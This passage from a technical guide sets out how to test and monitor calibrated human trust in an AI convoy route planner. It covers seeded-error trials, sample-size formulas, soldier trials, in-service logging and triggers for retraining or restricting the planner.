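- The same five cases, as a share of all disagreements, which is the formula in the review's appendix: 5 / 75 = 7%

A reader who saw only an over-reliance figure of 7% might think the supervisor catches nearly all the planner's mistakes, when she accepts two in five of them. Published results should therefore include counts as well as percentages.

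The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight under-reliance, the more serious error in the worked convoy example. Eight experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and supervisor 2 would look well calibrated by that measure.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on a standard set of measures. They found that 20 of the 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task, and that few studies tracked how reliance changed over time. Most research has involved advice that is simply right or wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, as when a planner chooses the right road but gives the wrong arrival time. Testers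 then have to decide whether to score the whole suggestion or each part before using any of these formulas.

### Choosing a measure

No single measure covers attitude, behaviour and consequences, so testers should choose measures based on what they need to know. All the rates become uncertain when the log contains few wrong suggestions, which is one reason to plan for seeded errors.

| Question | Measure | Data needed | Blind spot |
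|---|---|---|---|
| How does the supervisor feel about the planner? | Trust questionnaire | Ratings, ideally before and after a mission | No score corresponds to a given reliability |
| Does the supervisor know how often the planner is right? | Forecast minus tested reliability | A forecast and test results for each condition | The supervisor may not act on the forecast |
| Does the supervisor accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones? | Acceptance of right suggestions and correct-rejection rate | Every decision and the right answer | Either rate looks good alone if the supervisor accepts or rejects everything |
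| Can the supervisor tell right suggestions from wrong ones? | d′ | The same log | Ignores how much harm each error does |
| Does the supervisor lean too far towards accepting or rejecting? | c, compared with its best value | The same log, plus the losses from each error | The best value changes with reliability and losses |
| Does the planner change the supervisor's mind when it should? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | The log, plus a first answer before each suggestion | Leaves out mistakes that both make |
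| Should training address the level of reliance or the ability to spot errors? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | First answers, right answers, losses and the information available | The benchmark is hard to estimate |
| How much does the mission lose? | Trust calibration distance | The value of each actual and best possible outcome | Includes errors that have nothing to do with trust |
| Does the supervisor examine suggestions? | Decision time, gaze and checks, by condition | A timed log and possibly an eye tracker | Looking at evidence doesn't prove understanding |

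## Running a trial and monitoring trust in service

To measure whether trust is calibrated, testers need a log that contains enough wrong suggestions and records the correct choice for every decision. They can arrange both in a trial, but in service nobody controls when threats occur, and staff may never learn whether a detour was necessary.

### The steps of a trial

Testers first choose the trial conditions, which for a route planner include the terrain, the age of the threat reports and the supervisor's workload. They add extra runs in the conditions where the planner makes most of its errors. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends measures that also account for stress and fatigue. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it fits a planner that steers uncrewed vehicles better than one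 that only advises a driver.

*A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) compared several ways of combining a human and an AI system in a simulated task involving roadside bombs. Just enlarging the map, without changing the density of bombs, greatly changed the relative performance of some combinations. The results also fell outside the range that simpler comparison cases were expected to set, so testers should measure the team directly instead of estimating its performance from its parts.

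Next, each supervisor chooses routes without the planner, using the same map, messages and time limits as in the runs with it. Half should do this first and half should start with the planner, so that practice does not favour either arrangement. Supervisors also need their usual data in the unaided runs. The operators in DASH 3 didn't have theirs, which made the comparison with the software hard to interpret.

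Testers then insert, or seed, wrong suggestions of each known type and make the planner miss some threats. Each seeded error needs a clue that the supervisor could find in the time available, because otherwise the supervisor could reject it only by luck.

The planner's past failures are the best source of realistic errors. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, took this approach with US soldiers in a virtual exercise that included mistakes people and machines had made in earlier exercises.

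During the runs, supervisors should answer messages and watch cameras as they would on a mission, and the convoy should keep moving while they decide. The Department of Defense advises testers to concentrate on whether the display supports an informed decision when a person must approve each action, and to find out whether the system's alerts get an effective response when the person only monitors and intervenes. A trial of a veto rule should therefore include some wrong suggestions that arrive while the supervisor is busy.

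Finally, testers compare the team with the supervisor alone and the planner alone on the same or closely matched routes.

### How many wrong suggestions a trial needs

The number of wrong suggestions determines how precisely testers can estimate the correct-rejection rate. If the true rate is p and testers want a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus E, they need about:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

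Students in the vehicle experiments rejected about 73% of wrong suggestions. To estimate a similar rate to within 10 percentage points, a trial needs 3.84 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.01, or about 76, wrong suggestions. A planner that is wrong 5% of the time would have to make about 1,500 suggestions to produce that many, which would take about 127 hours at RoboLeader's pace of six suggestions per half-hour mission. If testers seed errors so that 20% of suggestions are wrong, 380 suggestions and 32 hours are enough.

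Those 76 wrong suggestions are enough to estimate only one overall rate. Estimating the rate as precisely for each of four types of error takes 304. Comparing two displays takes even more, about 266 wrong suggestions per display for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 73% to 83%.

The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person are not. In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants who saw no reasons accepted 54% of wrong suggestions. If their decisions had been independent, about one participant in 40 would have accepted all six wrong suggestions, but 6 of the 20 did.

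Testers can allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong suggestions each supervisor sees. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The table is based on an assumed ρ of 0.2, though the RoboLeader results suggest it could be higher.

| Wrong suggestions per supervisor | Wrong suggestions needed in total | Supervisors needed |
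|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 |
| 4 | 122 | 31 |
| 8 | 183 | 23 |
| 20 | 365 | 19 |

Under this assumption, a trial needs at least 16 supervisors, no matter how many decisions each one makes. A team that can recruit only five experienced supervisors should still test them, but should report each person's results separately instead of treating their combined decisions as a large sample.

### How seeded errors change behaviour

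Supervisors who see frequent errors in a trial can learn to distrust a good planner, just as they can in training. They may also adjust sensibly to the trial's error rate, in which case its results will poorly predict what they do in service.

Sensitivity (d′) is more likely than the correct-rejection rate to carry over to service from a trial seeded with many wrong suggestions. Supervisor 1 in the earlier log had a sensitivity of 1.66. If both kinds of error are equally bad and a quarter of the suggestions are wrong, she makes the most correct decisions by leaning slightly towards acceptance, and she rejects 57% of the wrong ones. If only 5% are wrong, most of her suspicions will be mistaken, so she should lean much further towards acceptance. She would then reject only 17% of the wrong suggestions, although her sensitivity would be unchanged.

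Seeding can also make the supervisor look more useful than she is. In her log, where 25% of suggestions were wrong, she and the planner made 84% of decisions correctly, compared with 75% for the planner alone. Suppose she still accepted 92% of right suggestions and rejected 60% of wrong ones when only 5% were wrong. The pair would be correct 90.4% of the time and the planner alone 95%. At these acceptance and rejection rates, her supervision adds correct decisions only if the planner is wrong more than about 12% of the time. Testers should recalculate the comparison at the error rate they expect in service.

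A trial can start with a long run at the realistic error rate, when each supervisor may see only one or two errors, and then increase the rate. The first run shows how people respond to a rare mistake, and the second provides enough errors to estimate sensitivity. Supervisors should know that some suggestions will be wrong, but not how many.

Seeding errors during real missions is much harder to justify. Even if the software withdrew a false suggestion as soon as the supervisor accepted it, the supervisor would have lost time they might have needed to deal with a real threat.

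### Trials with soldiers

Most research on people working with autonomous systems has not involved crews at risk. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) cites a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 studies, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world. Soldiers have more relevant experience than a student in a simulator and, on a mission, far more to lose. They could therefore be more careful about accepting a detour, or more willing to follow the machine, as people in the smoke-filled hallway were.

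In 2023, the US defence department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its guidebook, by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice, appeared in April 2025. According to the online summary *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), the guidebook recommends how to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and emphasises the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

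A second summary, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), reports that the Center treats calibrated trust as a process in which people work towards an appropriate amount of trust, based on the machine's strengths and weaknesses. On this definition, a trial before deployment can't permanently settle how much to trust the machine. The summary also lists two companion guides, one on designing human-machine teams and one on what a test strategy for AI should consider. These summaries give no sample sizes or rules for seeding errors, and a method for weapons would need adapting for route planning.

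As part of the Center's work, Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire. In one event, a virtual exercise, 26 soldiers used an armed drone and a four-legged robot while the researchers measured their performance, their trust and their reliance on the equipment. Another event, with 23 soldiers, included AI mission-planning software. The researchers often gave questionnaires before and after training and again after missions, which helps separate the effect of the training from that of using the system.

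The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones did not cover combat. Some questions had soldiers choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. The researchers analysed which answers went together and found four groups, one of which made little sense. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and blamed some confusing questions. Testers can copy the progression from cheap exercises to realistic ones, but the questionnaire is not yet ready to adopt.

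Equipment failures can also disrupt realistic trials. In the live-fire event, 18 soldiers used drones in groups, with varying success, until all three drones had broken. A fault in the four-legged robot prevented two of the six soldiers assigned to it from finishing a round of practice. The paper describes the methods but not the soldiers' results because the researchers were still analysing the recordings.

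### The US Army's team-trust toolkit

Trust can change several times during a mission, and a questionnaire at the end will miss these changes. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Software Development Documentation and User Guide* (Neubauer, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2023) describes software from the US Army Research Laboratory that tracks trust across a whole team.

The toolkit's first version has two parts. One sends any of ten trust surveys to a participant's tablet, phone or computer, at set times or on demand. The other analyses how much each team member sends and receives, who connects whom in the network, and what kinds of words they use. The toolkit lines up the results with events in the scenario so researchers can check what happened just before trust rose or fell. In a convoy trial, they could see whether trust fell after a bad detour, and whether only the supervisor who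 took the detour lost trust or the whole crew did.

Communication is only indirect evidence of trust. One display of simulated data shows one person accounting for 92% of a team's communication over 23 seconds. In a real crew, that person might distrust the planner or just be passing on an urgent order. Analysing speech also adds errors, because Neubauer and colleagues report that the accuracy of automatic transcription had remained low. They planned to add physiological and behavioural measures later.

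The toolkit colours high trust green and low trust red, which could mislead a commander in conditions where the planner is often wrong. Testers should therefore show the planner's tested reliability beside each trust score.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Some decisions have no correct answer to score them against. A trial in October 2025 examined this problem in military medicine, using methods from In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK government's defence laboratory, describes the trial's design.

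Medics worked through simulated emergencies with many casualties, first on a desktop and then in virtual reality. The researchers recorded each medic's priorities, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim, or favour a casualty from a similar military background. They also recorded how much weight each medic gave to how long and how well a casualty might live.

An AI system then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. According to the announcement, which gives no results, the findings will inform Dstl's research on human-AI teaming.

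Hiding the fact that a decision-maker is an AI separates the effect of shared priorities from medics' opinions of machines, but the trial then can't show how willing medics would be to delegate to something they knew was a machine. Willingness to delegate also doesn't measure calibration, because a medic may prefer a decision-maker who shares the medic's bias, and that bias could conflict with medical ethics or the law.

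Testers of a route planner could borrow part of the design. Before the trial, the commander would state how much added risk to a village is acceptable to protect the convoy. The trial would include both suggestions that follow that priority and suggestions that break it. Testers could then count how often supervisors noticed the difference, without claiming the priority itself was correct.

### What to log in service

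Even a well-designed trial covers only a small part of what will happen in service. Razin and Alexander recount that tests of the Patriot missile system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in the tests. There had also been repeated reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. Razin and Alexander argue that testers have to keep assessing trust after the first measurement.

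MITRE's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024) uses a ground vehicle with an AI planner as its example. The outputs it lists for fielding such a system include logs, limits on safe performance, and checks for model drift, which is a gradual change in how well a model performs.

For each suggestion, the log should record:

- the planner's version, the terrain and the state of the sensors
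- the reports the planner used, with their times, and its stated confidence
- what the display showed and which reports the supervisor opened
- the decision, how long it took, and any reason given
- what staff later learned about both roads

The log should also include threats the planner missed and close calls. Supervisors will report these less honestly if commanders use the log to punish them, so staff should keep routine reviews separate from discipline.

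### Judging outcomes that nobody saw

When a supervisor rejects a detour, the convoy learns about conditions on the main road but not on the detour. A journey without incident doesn't prove that the suggestion was wrong, because a bomb may have failed to explode. When the supervisor accepts the detour, nobody sees what would have happened on the main road.

The best evidence about an untravelled road comes from sending a drone or patrol to inspect it soon afterwards, if that is safe. Otherwise, staff can replay the decision by giving other supervisors the same display and messages. This shows whether the choice was reasonable given the information at the time, but not whether the threat was real.

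Expert reviewers can use reports that arrived later to judge whether a suggestion was right. Two of them should judge each case separately, without knowing what the supervisor chose, which could sway them. Staff can also simulate both routes many times with different assumptions about where the threat was. If the detour does better under nearly all of these assumptions, the suggestion was probably right. If the ranking depends on one uncertain assumption, the reviewers should mark the case "unclear". Staff can then calculate the error rates twice, counting the unclear suggestions first as right and then as wrong.

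Staff need to review a random sample of accepted suggestions as well as the rejected ones, because reviewing only rejections would never reveal a wrong acceptance. Sampling each condition separately keeps the many easy decisions from crowding out the difficult ones.

### An example dashboard

This invented dashboard covers one month and 400 suggestions. Staff reviewed all 30 rejected suggestions and 30 accepted ones from each condition, except in the last row, where they reviewed all 24. The estimated reliability leaves out unanswered suggestions.

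| Terrain and age of the threat report | Accepted / rejected / unanswered | Supervisor opened the report | Reliability in testing | Estimated reliability this month | Wrong suggestions accepted (estimate) | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, under one hour | 232 / 5 / 3 | 20% | 95% | 96% | 8 | 3 |
| Open road, over four hours | 58 / 8 / 4 | 54% | 75% | 72% | 14 | 3 |
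| Town, under one hour | 46 / 12 / 2 | 60% | 80% | 53% | 18 | 3 |
| Town, over four hours | 24 / 5 / 1 | 13% | 40% | 41% | 14 | 2 |

Staff estimate the number of wrong acceptances by scaling up from a sample. In towns with fresh reports, 12 of the 30 accepted suggestions they reviewed were wrong, which implies about 18 wrong among all 46 accepted there. In the first row, they found one error among 30 suggestions, so the true number among all 232 could be anywhere from 1 to about 40. Reviewing more suggestions from that row would improve the estimate of the total more than reviewing more from towns.

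The planner's reliability in towns with fresh reports has fallen from 80% to about 53%. The test figure came from only 30 suggestions, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred comparisons. Staff should look for a cause and meanwhile require a check in towns where time allows.

In the last row, the planner is performing as it did in testing, but supervisors opened the threat report for only 4 of 30 suggestions. An unchecked detour is still worth taking here, but with the losses in the worked convoy example, a perfect check would be worth a wait of up to 12 minutes. Supervisors therefore need prompts to check and practice in checking.

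Across all four rows, the 11 wrong rejections lost 1,980 minutes, while the 54 or so wrong acceptances lost only about 1,080.

### When to retrain or restrict

Staff should agree on the triggers before the planner enters service, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month.

| What staff observe | First response |
|---|---|
| The planner sends a convoy into serious danger, or nearly does | Restrict the affected function at once and investigate |
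| Reliability in one condition falls clearly below its test result | Require checks or manual routes in that condition |
| The developers change the planner, its maps or its data sources | Repeat the fixed test scenarios before use, then retrain where behaviour has changed |
| The convoy enters terrain or weather that the tests left out | Treat the planner's reliability as unknown and collect evidence |
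| Supervisors stop checking where errors are common | Prompt them, then give them practice with seeded errors |
| Supervisors reject more right suggestions | Review their reasons and practise accepting good detours |
| More suggestions go unanswered | Reduce the number of vehicles per supervisor |

Statistical triggers produce false alarms. Comparing four conditions every month makes 48 comparisons a year. If staff act on any difference that chance would produce 5% of the time, they will investigate two or three harmless changes a year. A 1% limit reduces that to about one every two years, but staff will take longer to notice a real decline. They can use the 5% limit to start an inquiry and the 1% limit to restrict the planner. They should act on a single serious failure even if neither limit has been reached.
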